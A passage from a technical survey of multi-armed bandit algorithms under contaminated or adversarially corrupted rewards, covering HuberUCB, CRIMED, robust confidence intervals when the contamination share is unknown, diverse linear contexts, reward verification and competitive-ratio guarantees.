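In simulations with 100 runs, HuberUCB had logarithmic regret with heavy-tailed rewards and outliers around 100 and −1,000, while Exp3 and two versions of UCB designed for heavy tails had linear regret. I find the experiment with 0-or-1 rewards harder to interpret. The three arms had means of 0.1, 0.97 and 0.99, and at ε = 3% the outliers lowered the best arm's observed mean to 0.960 and raised the second arm's to 0.971. The second arm therefore looked better from the observations alone, yet HuberUCB found the best one. Its analysis assumes that the learner knows each arm's true variance, and for 0-or-1 rewards the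 variance almost determines the mean, so knowing the variances may explain the result.

### CRIMED and the exact limit for normal rewards

Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, worked out the exact cost of contamination for normal rewards with a known variance. For σ = 1, the smallest gap that any algorithm can resolve is

Δmin = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. This is twice the bias of the median. Above this gap, an algorithm that does well on every instance must play an inferior arm at least about log T/kl times, where kl is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that contamination can leave between the two arms.

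The adversary makes the divergence small by adding false high rewards to the inferior arm and false low rewards to the better arm, until the ratio of the two reward densities stays between two fixed limits. High and low rewards then give only limited evidence. The false rewards look ordinary, so a learner cannot discard them as easily as it could far outliers.

For a gap of 0.2σ and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 690 plays on clean data. It rises to about 1,080 at ε = 1% and 9,700 at ε = 5%. At ε = 8%, Δmin exceeds the gap, so the learner cannot tell the arms apart.

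CRIMED matches this bound as T grows, for any ε below 1/2. It is an index policy, but it plays the arm with the lowest index:

N·kl(median − Δmin, highest median) + log N.

The first part measures the evidence that the arm is inferior, which is zero for the arm with the highest median. The second part makes the learner return to arms it has seldom played. The theorem also requires the learner to play each arm a minimum number of times at the start, about 110 for ε = 1% and 10,000 rounds. Agrawal and colleagues believe that only their proof needs this, and a version that starts with one play per arm did about as well in their simulations.

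Those simulations used means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5, ε = 1% and 10,000 rounds, repeated 100 times. When the outliers were around 10 for the two inferior arms and −20 for the best one, the non-robust version of the algorithm had linear regret. CRIMED's regret stayed logarithmic and was lower than that of the algorithm by Basu and colleagues. Drawing the outliers instead from a heavy-tailed distribution with no mean made no significant difference.

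The table compares the gaps that the three guarantees require, as multiples of σ, for normal rewards and a million rounds. The HuberUCB figures assume β = 4σ.

| Algorithm | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| crUCB, trimmed mean | 1.5 | 9.1 | 24 |
| HuberUCB | 0.34 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| CRIMED | 0.025 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Most of the difference lies in the proofs, since crUCB worked in simulations far outside its guarantee. The guarantees also cover different cases. CRIMED's is for normal rewards with a known variance, HuberUCB's is for any rewards with finite variance, and crUCB's holds against an adversary that sees all past and future rewards.

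### Finding the best arm

Altschuler and colleagues studied a learner whose only goal is to identify the arm with the highest median in as few plays as possible. The learner plays each inferior arm on the order of 1/(Δ − U)² times, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the best one and U is the sum of their unavoidable biases. They prove a lower bound of nearly the same order, so subtracting the bias from the gap is the right correction, as in the regret problem.

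They also show that the bias depends on what the adversary can see. An adversary that chooses the false values but not which rewards become false can shift the median by about ε/2 in quantile. A malicious adversary can shift it by ε, by replacing genuine rewards above the median with very low ones. For normal rewards and ε = 5%, the bias is 0.066σ with the first adversary and 0.126σ with the second. At a gap of 0.2σ, the learner needs about nine times as many plays as on clean data against the first, but cannot identify the best arm at all against the second.

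### The price on clean data

When ε = 0, a robust index policy still has logarithmic regret, but with a larger constant. The increase depends on how much contamination the learner allows for.

crUCB widens its bonus by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), which multiplies the number of times it plays an inferior arm by the square of that factor. This is an increase of 23% at α = 5% and 56% at α = 10%. CRIMED's loss follows from its index. With a gap of 0.2σ and a million rounds, the best algorithm for clean data plays the inferior arm about 690 times, while CRIMED plays it about 820 times if it allows for 1% contamination and 1,050 times if it allows for 5%.

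HuberUCB loses more, at least in theory. Its bonus contains a term that shrinks slowly, like 1/√(log(1/ε)), as ε falls. At β = 4σ, allowing for 1% contamination instead of none makes the noise part of the bonus 3.6 times as wide, so the algorithm needs about 13 times as many plays when the gap is small. Basu and colleagues used β between 0.1σ and 1.5σ in their main experiments because smaller values worked better than the theory suggests.

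The estimator also loses precision. For normal rewards, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean for the same accuracy. The problem can be far worse if rewards are asymmetric, because the arm with the highest median may not have the highest mean. In an uncontaminated example from Basu and colleagues, three arms have means of 0.44, 0.62 and 0.95 but medians of 0.41, 0.58 and 0.49. A learner that ranks arms by median settles on the second and loses 0.33 per round. Huber's estimator avoids this if β is around 4σ.

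*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) aims to avoid extra regret on clean data. Its algorithm, M2UCB-V, ranks items from clicks using a mean of medians. It takes the medians of small sets of observations, which filters out isolated false values, and averages them. Regret on clean data is logarithmic, and corruption adds a term tied to its total amount. The paper describes robustness as free because the estimator behaves like an ordinary mean when no data are false. In general, the estimator matches the mean's rate but not its constant. For normal data, averaging the medians of groups of three gives a variance about 35% higher than that of the mean.

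*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still cites the 2024 papers on HuberUCB and CRIMED for unbounded contamination. Tani and Futami's linear-bandit algorithm handles heavy-tailed noise combined with a total corruption budget C, and it matches the best-known rate for heavy-tailed noise when C = 0.

A learner that assumes too large an ε incurs the extra regret described above and may lose its guarantee for smaller gaps. With the trimmed mean, assuming too small an ε is more dangerous. If 5 of 100 rewards are false and equal to 1,000, trimming 3% at each end leaves two of them in, and the estimate is off by about 21. The median can be computed without ε, but its bonus depends on ε. If the bonus is too small, the learner may drop the best arm after a few bad observations and lose the logarithmic rate.

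In Niss and Tewari's simulations, overestimating α or slightly underestimating it had little effect, and a moderate α worsened the results only slightly at ε = 0. The assumed noise level σ₀ mattered much more. Underestimating σ₀ often improved the results, while overestimating it worsened them. The simulations used 1,000 rounds and random contamination, so they provide little evidence about a malicious adversary.

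### Why early samples remain a weak point

A robust average works only if most of the observations behind it are genuine. Lykouris and colleagues note that UCB and similar algorithms base most of their decisions on a few observations from the start of the run. If each reward is falsified independently with probability ε = 5%, more than half of an arm's first 20 rewards are false in only about one in two billion runs. But an adversary limited only by a total budget can falsify all 20.

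In the earlier example with means of 0.9 and 0.5, the adversary needed just under 100 of corruption to make UCB abandon the better arm. If the learner uses the median with the same bonus, and rewards stay close to their means, about 50 is enough. The adversary replaces the first 55 rewards from the better arm with 0 and changes nothing afterwards. The zeros remain the majority through the arm's 109th play, which keeps the median at 0, and by then the arm's index has fallen below the other arm's.

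The median reduces the total corruption the attack requires. To shift an average of n rewards by s, the adversary must change the rewards by n·s in total. To shift the median by s, it only has to move slightly more than half of them, for a total of about n·s/2. The median protects better than the mean if the budget limits the number of false rewards instead of their total size, because one enormous value can ruin a mean at any n. Even then, it gives no protection after an arm's first reward, because the median of one observation is that observation. Forced exploration raises the number of rewards the adversary has to falsify, but only to order log T, because a policy with logarithmic regret can't play an arm that looks bad more often than that.

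crUCB, HuberUCB and CRIMED are also deterministic apart from ties, so they gain nothing if the adversary is committed.

Niss and Tewari forbid this attack by requiring that at most a share ε of the rewards from each arm be false at any time. When they broke this rule and put all the false rewards at the beginning of the run, every algorithm they tested did badly, and only Tsallis-INF and a related randomized algorithm recovered somewhat. They left out BARBAR because its first epoch would have lasted the whole 1,000 rounds.

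An index policy can survive a concentrated attack only if its margin depends on the number of plays, as the C/N term in SE-WR does. If at most m of an arm's n observed rewards are false, their median lies between the 1/2 − m/n and 1/2 + m/n quantiles of the genuine rewards. For normal rewards, this limits the error after 10m plays to about 0.25σ, apart from noise. With m = 1,000, the learner would have to play every arm 10,000 times to guarantee that accuracy, and it would have to know or guess m.

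## Can one adapt to an unknown share of bad data?

A statistician who doesn't know what share of the data is bad can estimate a mean almost as accurately as one who does. But an interval that reliably contains the mean usually has to be much longer when the share is unknown. This matters for bandits because many bandit algorithms use such intervals to choose actions.

In this section, the data are a single batch of n observations from Huber's model, in which the false observations come from an arbitrary distribution Q. Unless stated otherwise, genuine observations are normal with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. The statistician cannot learn ε from the data, because Q may produce values that look genuine.

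### Estimating the mean

The median can estimate a normal mean without knowing ε, the share of bad data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) bounds the median's error by about 2.57·(1.36/√n + ε) with probability 95%, provided 1/√n + ε is small. For 10,000 observations and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.06. Even when ε is known, no estimator can improve on the order 1/√n + ε, so not knowing ε does not worsen the order of the error.

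Other robust estimators, such as the trimmed mean, take an assumed share β as an input. They guarantee an error of at most some f(β) if β is at least ε, and nothing otherwise. Lepski's method chooses β from the data:

1. Compute the estimate for each β in a grid.
2. Draw an interval of radius f(β) around each estimate.
3. Take the smallest β whose interval meets the intervals of all larger β.

In the following made-up example, the true mean is 5, ε is 8% and f(β) = 0.05 + 2β.

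| Assumed share β | Estimate | Radius f(β) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.30 | 0.85 | 4.45 to 6.15 |
| 20% | 5.10 | 0.45 | 4.65 to 5.55 |
| 10% | 5.15 | 0.25 | 4.90 to 5.40 |
| 5% | 5.50 | 0.15 | 5.35 to 5.65 |
| 2.5% | 5.90 | 0.10 | 5.80 to 6.00 |

The interval for 2.5% does not meet the one for 5%, so the method picks 5% and returns 5.50. That share is too low, but the error is still bounded. The intervals for 10% and above all contain the true mean, so they all meet, and the method never picks a share above 10%. If it picks a smaller share, the interval for that share must meet the one for 10%. The chosen estimate is then within 2·f(10%) of the estimate for 10%, which is within f(10%) of the true mean. The error is therefore at most 3·f(10%) = 0.75, and here it is 0.50.

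Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) showed in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that this works for any robust estimator with such a guarantee. If the statistician instead returns a point that lies in every interval from the chosen share upwards (here, between 5.35 and 5.40), the factor 3 falls to 2, and no method that uses only the estimates and their radii can guarantee a smaller factor. A fine grid needs little computation, since steps of 10% from β = 40% down to 0.1% take about 60 runs of the estimator.

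The method requires that the statistician know the function f, that f not decrease as β grows, and that ε lie below the level at which the estimator breaks down, which is always less than one half. It also allows only one unknown input, whereas in Jain and colleagues' counterexample the variance is unknown too. Suppose 90% of the observations are 0 and 10% are 21. The genuine value may always be 0, with 10% false data, or the data may be clean with a mean of 2.1. The genuine variance is zero in the first case and ε is zero in the second, so an estimator given both the variance and ε would have essentially zero error. Without them, no estimate can be within 1 of both 0 and 2.1, and scaling up the data makes the error arbitrarily large.

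*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) uses the same result to treat known and unknown corruption levels as equivalent in many learning problems. But *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) finds that, in some settings, the error in estimating a whole density is larger when the contamination share is unknown.

In practice, assuming the wrong share of bad data may do little harm, even without Lepski's method. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true share at 20% and gave the estimators assumed shares from 1% to 46%. Most performed almost identically across that range, except a gradient-descent method, which did worse when the assumed share was too low. A few extreme outliers would still ruin a trimmed mean that trims too little, so the finding depends on the kind of corruption in the tests.

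### Why an interval is harder

If the statistician in the example trusted the chosen share of 5% and reported 5.50 ± 0.15, the interval would miss the true mean of 5. Widening it by the factor 3, to 5.50 ± 0.45, would still miss it. Lepski's method guarantees an error of at most a multiple of f(ε), but the statistician cannot compute f(ε) without knowing ε.

Suppose an ad has an observed click rate of 0.5 over a huge number of visitors, and up to 5% of the records may be false. The true rate could be anything from 0.474 to 0.526. The estimate 0.5 is exactly right if the data are clean and off by at most 0.026 if 5% are false. But a confidence interval must cover the whole range, because any rate in that range could be the true one. The interval is at least 0.05 long even if every record is genuine, and more visitors do not shorten it.

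*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) studies observations that each count the successes in m trials, and finds that the interval's extra length remains even when ε = 0. For large m, these counts behave much like normal data, where larger samples do shorten the interval, though very slowly.

### The price for a normal mean

Luo and Gao require an interval to contain μ with the stated probability for every Q and every ε up to 5%. They then ask how short it can be at the actual ε. If the statistician knows ε, the best length is of order 1/√n + ε. If not, it is of order

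1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

They prove that no valid interval can have a length of lower order, and they construct one that attains this order. Even with clean data, its length is of order 1/√(log n), compared with 1/√n for the textbook interval.

The lower bound comes from a testing problem. A short valid interval lets a statistician test any proposed mean by checking whether the interval contains it. If two means produce nearly identical data, one with 5% contamination and the other with none, no valid interval can reliably exclude either.

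Suppose the data are clean with mean 0. For the same data to come from a true mean of r with 5% bad data, the bad data would have to fill the difference between the observed density and 95% of the density centred on r. This is possible only where the density centred on r is at most 20/19 of the observed density. Their ratio at x is exp(rx − r²/2), which passes 20/19 at about x = 0.051/r. Beyond that point, a mean of r would produce too many large observations to match the data. But n normal observations rarely reach beyond √(2 log n), so if r is below about 0.051/√(2 log n), the sample will almost never contain an observation large enough to reveal the difference.

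For a million observations, this gives r ≈ 0.0096 in either direction, so in most runs on clean data a valid 95% interval must be at least 0.019 long, compared with 0.0039 for the textbook interval. Halving the textbook interval takes four times as much data, while halving the 0.019 minimum takes more than 10²⁴ observations.

The ε term arises similarly. If a share ε of the data is false, the false observations can hide any part of the tail with probability below about ε. The useful range then ends near √(2 log(1/ε)), however large n is.

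### How the tails shorten the interval

In Huber's model, false data can add observations to a tail but cannot remove genuine ones, so a statistician can reject a candidate mean if the data have too few observations in the tail. For example, a million clean observations with mean 0 are enough to reject a mean of 0.05. If the mean were 0.05, at least 95% of the data would come from a normal distribution centred there, and at least about 1,510 observations should exceed 3. The clean data contain about 1,350, and chance explains a difference of only about 40. Counts in the middle of the data are no help in rejecting 0.05, because that mean requires at least 494,000 observations above 0 and there are about 500,000.

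Luo and Gao's interval uses many tail levels at once. Let q(p) be the value below which a share p of the observations lie, and Φ the normal distribution function. The lower end is the largest value of

q(2Φ(−t)) + t − 2/t

over t between 1.6 and a limit that grows like √(log n), and the upper end is its mirror image. The formula does not contain ε. A larger t gives a tighter bound, and contamination limits which t are useful.

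The formula establishes the rate, but its intervals are much longer than necessary at realistic sample sizes. With a million clean observations, the limit on t is about 3 and the interval is about 0.9 long, while a median interval that assumes ε = 5% is about 0.26 long. Counting observations more than 2.95 away from each proposed mean, as in the example, and allowing two standard deviations for chance gives a valid interval about 0.06 long. The shortest valid interval at this sample size is therefore between 5 and 16 times the textbook length.

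### The shape of the genuine distribution

The argument depends on how fast the tails of the genuine data's distribution shrink. A Laplace density with mean μ is proportional to exp(−|x − μ|). Shifting it by r changes the density by a factor of at most e^r at any point, so false data can hide a small shift even far into the tails. If up to 5% of the data may be false, distributions with means 0.05 above or below the true mean can produce data distributed exactly like clean data. A confidence interval that allows for this must be at least 0.10 long, even with unlimited clean data.

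Luo and Gao work out the best length for several families when ε is unknown:

| Genuine distribution | Order of the shortest interval |
|---|---|
| Student's t, Laplace | Constant |
| Normal | (1/log n + 1/log(1/ε))^(1/2) |
| Density proportional to exp(−\|x\|^b), b > 1 | (1/log n + 1/log(1/ε))^((b−1)/b) |
| Average of k uniform variables | (1/n + ε)^(1/k) |

Lighter tails give shorter intervals when ε is unknown. If the statistician knows ε, the shape of the distribution hardly matters, and the interval length is of order 1/√n + ε for all of these distributions except the averages of one or two uniform variables. For the average of three, a million clean observations give an interval length of 0.01 with ε unknown and 0.001 with ε known, ignoring constants.

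The advantage of normal data disappears if the standard deviation σ is unknown, or if the adversary can delete genuine observations as well as add false ones. When σ is unknown, a slightly narrower normal density lies below a wider one in both tails, so false data can fill the difference even if the means also differ. The shortest interval is then a constant multiple of σ, even if the statistician knows σ to within a factor of two. An adversary that can delete observations can empty a tail, which also stops the interval from shrinking. In both cases, a statistician who knows ε still gets an interval length of 1/√n + ε.

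A tighter upper bound on ε reduces the extra length in proportion. If the statistician knows that ε is at most 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million observations, the length increases by at most a constant factor.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a mean with d coordinates. When ε is unknown, the smallest possible diameter of a confidence set is of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), whereas a point estimate can reach error of order √(d/n) + ε in polynomial time. The set is also hard to compute for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, a class that covers many standard methods. To reach diameter 1/√m, such an algorithm requires either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that the number of samples needed grows like d^m. For d = 20 and m =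 10, d^m is about 10¹³, and the diameter is still about 0.3, ignoring constants.

Not knowing ε lengthens the confidence interval less when the adversary is weaker. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that a false observation may have any mean but carries the same normal measurement noise as the rest. A laboratory might, for example, sample the wrong cells but measure them correctly. The best length on clean data is then of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.032 for a million observations, against 0.001 with ε known. If the noise variance is also unknown, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.18. The statistician has to assume this weaker adversary in advance, because an interval valid for Huber's model cannot attain the shorter length.

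*Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) finds that the answer depends on why values are missing. If a constant share is missing completely at random, a confidence interval must be exponentially longer when the share is unknown than when it is known, as in Huber's model. If a constant share is missing for reasons related to the values themselves, not knowing the share doesn't lengthen the interval, because it is already long when the share is known.

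An interval that shrinks like 1/√n can also be as short, up to a constant factor, as if the share of bad data were known. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) studies the regression y = bx + z, where a share ε of the noise terms z is arbitrary but independent of x. Its basic interval contains every b for which the average of sign(xb − y)·x is close to zero. At the true b, this is the average of −sign(z)·x, which has expected value zero whatever the noise looks like, because x is symmetric around zero and independent of z. The interval's length is of order 1/√(n(1 − ε)²), the same as when ε is known, so if half the noise terms are corrupted, reaching the same length takes four times as much data.

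### What carries over to bandits

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, describe confidence intervals that stay valid at every time as an integral part of bandit algorithms. They built such intervals for contaminated data with ε, the share of bad data, as an input, and left open whether a robust interval needs to know it. Luo and Gao later found that for normal data it does not, but that the interval is longer without it. Bandit intervals likewise take the corruption budget as an input, for example through the C/N term in SE-WR's margin.

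The rest of the link is an inference. Elimination rules compare confidence intervals. Suppose such a rule must allow for 5% contamination, and two arms with normal rewards have means 0.01 apart. Even if all the data are clean, the learner must consider that the true ranking could be the reverse, hidden by false data. By the density argument, it would need about 10²³ plays to rule this out. If it knew the data were clean, about 140,000 plays would be enough over a million rounds. Adaptive estimates do not help here, because the rule also needs a bound on their error.

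A learner can adapt to an unknown corruption budget C, without ever using C, if it fixes its exploration in advance. Suppose it shows each of two ads 10,000 times and then shows the one with the higher click rate for the rest of a million rounds. An action-observing adversary with budget C can shift the difference between the two measured rates by at most C/10,000. Apart from noise, the chosen ad is therefore worse by at most that amount, and the total loss from corruption is at most about 100·C. The general regret rate over T rounds is T^(2/3) + C·T^(1/3). The clean regret is higher than with adaptive exploration because the learner keeps testing an ad that already looks bad.

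A learner with low clean regret stops testing such an ad early, so the adversary can hide it by falsifying only those few plays. The learner then loses reward in nearly every round, and its loss can far exceed any fixed multiple of C. This is the biggest difference from the batch problem, where shifting an average by δ takes corruption of δn and causes an error of δ on those n samples. An estimator that gives the same answer on clean and contaminated data is acceptable there, because its permitted error grows with ε.

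A total budget also differs from a share because an adversary can concentrate it on the first plays of one arm. Over a whole run, though, the two resemble each other. A bound of 1/√n on the share allows √n false observations without changing the order of an interval's length. Similarly, a fixed guess of √T for the corruption budget does not change the order of a linear learner's regret.

The adversary's timing matters less for intervals than for regret. In Huber's model, the contaminating distribution Q does not react to anything, yet not knowing the share of bad data still makes confidence intervals for a normal mean exponentially wider. In a bandit, a committed adversary can react to past choices, but Tsallis-INF still keeps its expected regret within constant and logarithmic factors of the best rate achievable with a known budget. It can do this because it only has to keep its total loss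 small and never computes an interval. Its random choices also let it return to an arm without first establishing that the earlier evidence against that arm was false.

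## Which extra assumptions remove the tradeoff?

The adversary in this section sees the chosen arm unless stated otherwise. A learner can combine low clean regret with a linear dependence on an unknown corruption budget C if the features of the available arms vary enough at random. If the learner can also check the true reward in some rounds, the dependence on C can disappear. Accepting a fixed share of the best possible reward, or working from a rough upper bound on C, only selects a point on the tradeoff.

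### Arms whose features vary at random

The impossibility theorem relies on a learner that rarely plays the hidden arm and so learns little about it. In a linear bandit, other arms can supply the missing information if their features vary in the right direction. Bogunovic and colleagues study a problem where each arm's feature vector in each round is a centre point plus a small random perturbation. An adversary may choose the centre points in response to the learner's past choices but does not control the perturbations.

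The greedy learner fits θ to all past rewards by ordinary least squares and plays the arm with the highest estimated reward, with no uncertainty bonus or other deliberate exploration. It does not use C.

Suppose two arms have features near (1, 0) and (0, 1), and θ is (1/4, 1/8) in the clean instance and (1/4, 3/8) in the attacked one. With fixed features, the first arm has mean reward 1/4 in both instances, and if the learner's clean regret is 1,000, the adversary can hide the difference with a budget of 2,000. If each feature coordinate instead varies from round to round with standard deviation 0.1, the first arm's rewards differ between the instances by about 0.02 per round. The adversary then has to falsify nearly every round to keep the observations identical, which requires a budget of about 20,000 over a million rounds.

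The general condition is called diversity, and a constant λ₀ measures it. For every direction u of length 1, the average of ⟨u, a⟩² must be at least λ₀, even among the rounds in which the perturbation pushed arm a's estimated reward above some threshold. The second half of the condition is necessary because a greedy learner sees rewards only from arms that looked best. Picking such arms reduces the variation along the current estimate of θ but typically leaves plenty in the other directions. The regret bound then follows in three steps:

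1. After a start-up period, t rounds of greedy play give every direction a total squared weight of at least λ₀t/16.
2. Corruption of C therefore shifts the estimate of θ by at most 16C/(λ₀t). Noise adds an error of order √(d/t)/λ₀, up to logarithms.
3. The regret in a round is at most twice the error in θ. Summing over the rounds gives regret of order (√(dT) + C·log T)/λ₀, again up to logarithms in the first term.

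The theorem's tradeoff does not apply when the contexts are diverse, because the regret bound is then linear in the corruption budget C for every C and the clean regret is still of order √T. Bogunovic and colleagues show that regret of order C is unavoidable even with diverse contexts.

The bound's weakness is that it divides by λ₀. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d, and the bound is never better than d^1.5·√T + dC·log T. With normal perturbations of standard deviation η, λ₀ is of order η² up to a logarithm, so halving the perturbation makes both terms four times as large. The constants are also so large that, with five features and λ₀ = 0.05, the bound on clean data exceeds the largest possible regret until about 200 million rounds. In the one-dimensional example of Wei and colleagues, where early corruption distorts the regression for the whole run, the square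 of the later features is only 0.0005. Dividing by such a small number makes the bound exceed the largest possible regret at a million rounds.

Bogunovic and colleagues tested the greedy learner with 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and C = 50, averaging over 10 trials. With perturbations of η = 0.5, regret was nearly flat by the end, and regret at round 3,500 grew linearly with C, as the theorem predicts. Without perturbations, regret was still growing linearly at round 5,000 under the sign-reversing attack. Since C was below √T ≈ 71, even a small attack can cause linear regret growth in a greedy learner when the features stay fixed. In a sweep over η with C = 150, adding some perturbation made the largest difference, and regret changed little beyond a certain level. LinUCB and Thompson sampling were about as robust as the greedy learner under diversity, although the theorem does not cover them.

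Their other experiment used film ratings from MovieLens. They described each of 1,682 films by 15 numbers estimated from the ratings, took a random user's tastes as θ, and offered 30 random films per round for 20,000 rounds. With C = 150, all three algorithms recovered from the attacks, and the greedy learner's regret was only slightly higher than without an attack. They added no perturbations, so the random selection of films seems to have provided enough diversity. Bogunovic and colleagues note that a stronger attack than theirs might still cause linear regret.

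The assumption is plausible for a service that recommends from a large and changing catalogue to varied users. It fails for a platform with a dozen fixed ads and no information about its visitors. Each ad is then an arm with its own coordinate, so showing one ad gives no information about the others, and λ₀ is zero.

### Checking some of the rewards

The theorem also assumes that the adversary can falsify every reward the learner sees. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner use extra resources to get the true reward of the arm it plays, for example through a secure channel or an audit. In the theorem's noiseless instances, a single check of the hidden arm would reveal a reward of 3/8 instead of 1/8 and end the deception.

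With noisy rewards, the learner needs more checks. Secure-ETC, the simplest method of Rangi and colleagues, checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with probability 1 − 1/T, then plays that arm for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards. Its regret is of order Σ (log T)/Δ and its number of checks is of order Σ (log T)/Δ², as on clean data. Neither bound depends on the corruption budget C, so both hold even if the adversary falsifies every unchecked reward. Without checks, even a learner that knows C does worse, because its regret is at least of order C.

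In the example of two ads with click probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and a million visitors, the elimination rule SE-WR with C = 0 drops the worse ad after showing each ad at most 45,000 times. Checking every one of those showings takes about 90,000 checks, or 9% of the visitors. The number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of visitors, so the share would be much smaller with a hundred million visitors.

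Secure-ETC has a small probability of exploring until the end, so Rangi and colleagues also give Secure-UCB, a version of UCB that mixes exploration with exploitation. It checks the chosen arm's reward if the number of rewards recorded for that arm is at most 1200·log T divided by the squared estimated gap. Otherwise, it discards the reward. For the two ads, this limit is about 1.7 million, so Secure-UCB would check every visitor's reward. Its advantage appears only over much longer horizons.

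Logarithmic regret provably requires at least order log T checks. If the number of checks is of lower order, some attack raises the regret above any fixed power of log T.

The learner needs more checks when the gaps between arms are small. Suppose it can make only N checks and the adversary replaces every unchecked reward with a fair coin flip. Only the checked rewards are then informative, and they cannot separate K arms whose gaps are below about √(K/N). Rangi and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order T·√(K/N), so matching the clean rate √(KT) on every instance would require checking a constant share of all rounds. If each check counts as one unit of regret, the total of regret and checks is at least of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. A learner reaches this order, up to logarithms and factors of K, by dividing T^(2/3) checked plays equally among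 the arms and then playing only the one that did best.

Against a committed adversary, Secure-BARBAR does better when both C and the number of checks are small, and it doesn't need to know C. It checks the first B/K plays of each arm, where B is the number of checks allowed, and later keeps each epoch's average within a margin of the checked average. The corruption term in its regret is K times the smaller of C and T·√(K/B), up to logarithms. Against an action-observing adversary, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result for a known C but leave the case of an unknown C open.

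The assumption is more realistic when there is a true reward to check. A hospital can re-examine a patient, and a shop can compare reported sales with payments received. But if a bot made the search in a case of click fraud, no genuine visitor saw the ad, so an audit can show only that the record is false. Rangi and colleagues suggest future work on this kind of check, which flags a false reward without revealing the true one.

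### Settling for a share of the best reward

Zuo keeps the adversary and the available information as they are and weakens the goal. If C may be any amount that grows more slowly than T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, so he asks for a competitive ratio:

total reward ≥ (1 − ε)·(reward of always playing the best arm) − o(T).

Here ε is a small constant that the learner chooses, and o(T) is any amount that grows more slowly than T. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Zuo also shows that this guarantee is nearly the best possible, because for every algorithm there is some fixed ε > 0 and an attack with a sublinear budget that keeps the ratio at or below 1 − ε.

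His simpler algorithm, the smoothed myopic response, plays the arm with the highest observed average but gives every other arm a fixed probability ρ = ε/K in each round. To keep the best arm hidden, the adversary has to falsify the rewards in a share ρ of rounds. A budget of C therefore lasts on the order of C/(ρΔ) rounds and causes regret of order C/ρ. The constant exploration adds regret of up to ρT for each inferior arm.

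The regret is thus linear in an unknown C, but the clean regret is linear in T, so the theorem's tradeoff still applies. For a fixed gap, setting ρ to T^(−1/3) gives regret of T^(2/3) + C·T^(1/3), the same rate as exploring for a preset number of rounds. A constant ρ is the extreme case, where the learner withstands a budget proportional to T but has clean regret proportional to T.

Zuo's simulation had two arms with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, 100,000 rounds and a corruption budget of C = 1,000. The adversary changed every success of the better arm to a failure until its budget ran out. More exploration found the better arm sooner but led to larger losses in the long run. The table gives approximate losses calculated for the same setting, where always playing the better arm earns 50,000.

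| Exploration probability ρ | Loss on clean data | Loss under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 19,500 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 9,000 |

For two arms, ρ = 5% gives a target ratio of 90%, but the learner earns only about 61% of the best possible reward under the attack. This is consistent with the guarantee because C/ρ = 20,000 is part of the o(T) term, which is not yet small at this horizon.

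Zuo's other algorithm, the quantal response, chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(λψ), where ψ is the arm's observed average divided by the highest observed average. Arms that look much worse get fewer plays, which saves reward on clean data but lets an adversary hide a good arm with less corruption. The proof sets λ = 2K/ε. With two arms and ε = 10%, λ is 40, and an arm whose observed rewards are all zero is chosen next with probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The guarantee is then irrelevant at any practical horizon, although a smaller λ may work well.

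Constant exploration doesn't require the environment to have special properties, so any platform that can randomize could use it. It suits a service that can permanently give up a few percent of its revenue, but it is a poor fit for a clinical trial, because some patients would keep receiving a treatment that already looks worse.

### A rough upper bound on the budget

A learner that knows an upper bound Γ on C can run a known-budget algorithm with Γ as the budget. For linear rewards, the regret is then of order d√T + dΓ, which stays at the clean rate of d√T as long as Γ is at most about √T.

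With five features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the regret bound is 10,000 if Γ = C, 55,000 if Γ is ten times too high, and 505,000 if it is a hundred times too high, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a learner that knew C = 0, the bound would be 5,000.

SE-WR actually incurs this extra regret, so it isn't just an effect of a loose bound. Because its margin includes Γ/N, SE-WR plays each inferior arm at least about 2Γ/Δ times on clean data and loses about 2Γ per arm, whatever the gap Δ. If Γ = 10,000 and the run is long enough, that is about 20,000 lost clicks for each inferior ad. With ten ads and gaps of 0.1, SE-WR would not drop any of them within a million visitors.

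The lower bound of He and colleagues shows that no algorithm can avoid regret of this order, even when given an upper bound on C. Unlike a guess, however, a known upper bound guarantees that the true budget is below the robustness threshold.

Overestimating Γ is still usually safer than underestimating it. In SE-WR, each unit of overestimation adds about 2 to the regret per inferior arm, while a Γ that is too low can lead to linear regret. The increase per unit can be much larger in other algorithms. In the bound from *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, the factor κ makes it about a hundred times larger at click rates near 1%. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) handles a known budget C by adding γC rounds of random exploration at the start, where γ is proportional to K²d. Overestimating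 C by 100 therefore adds 100γ random rounds, whether or not anyone attacks.

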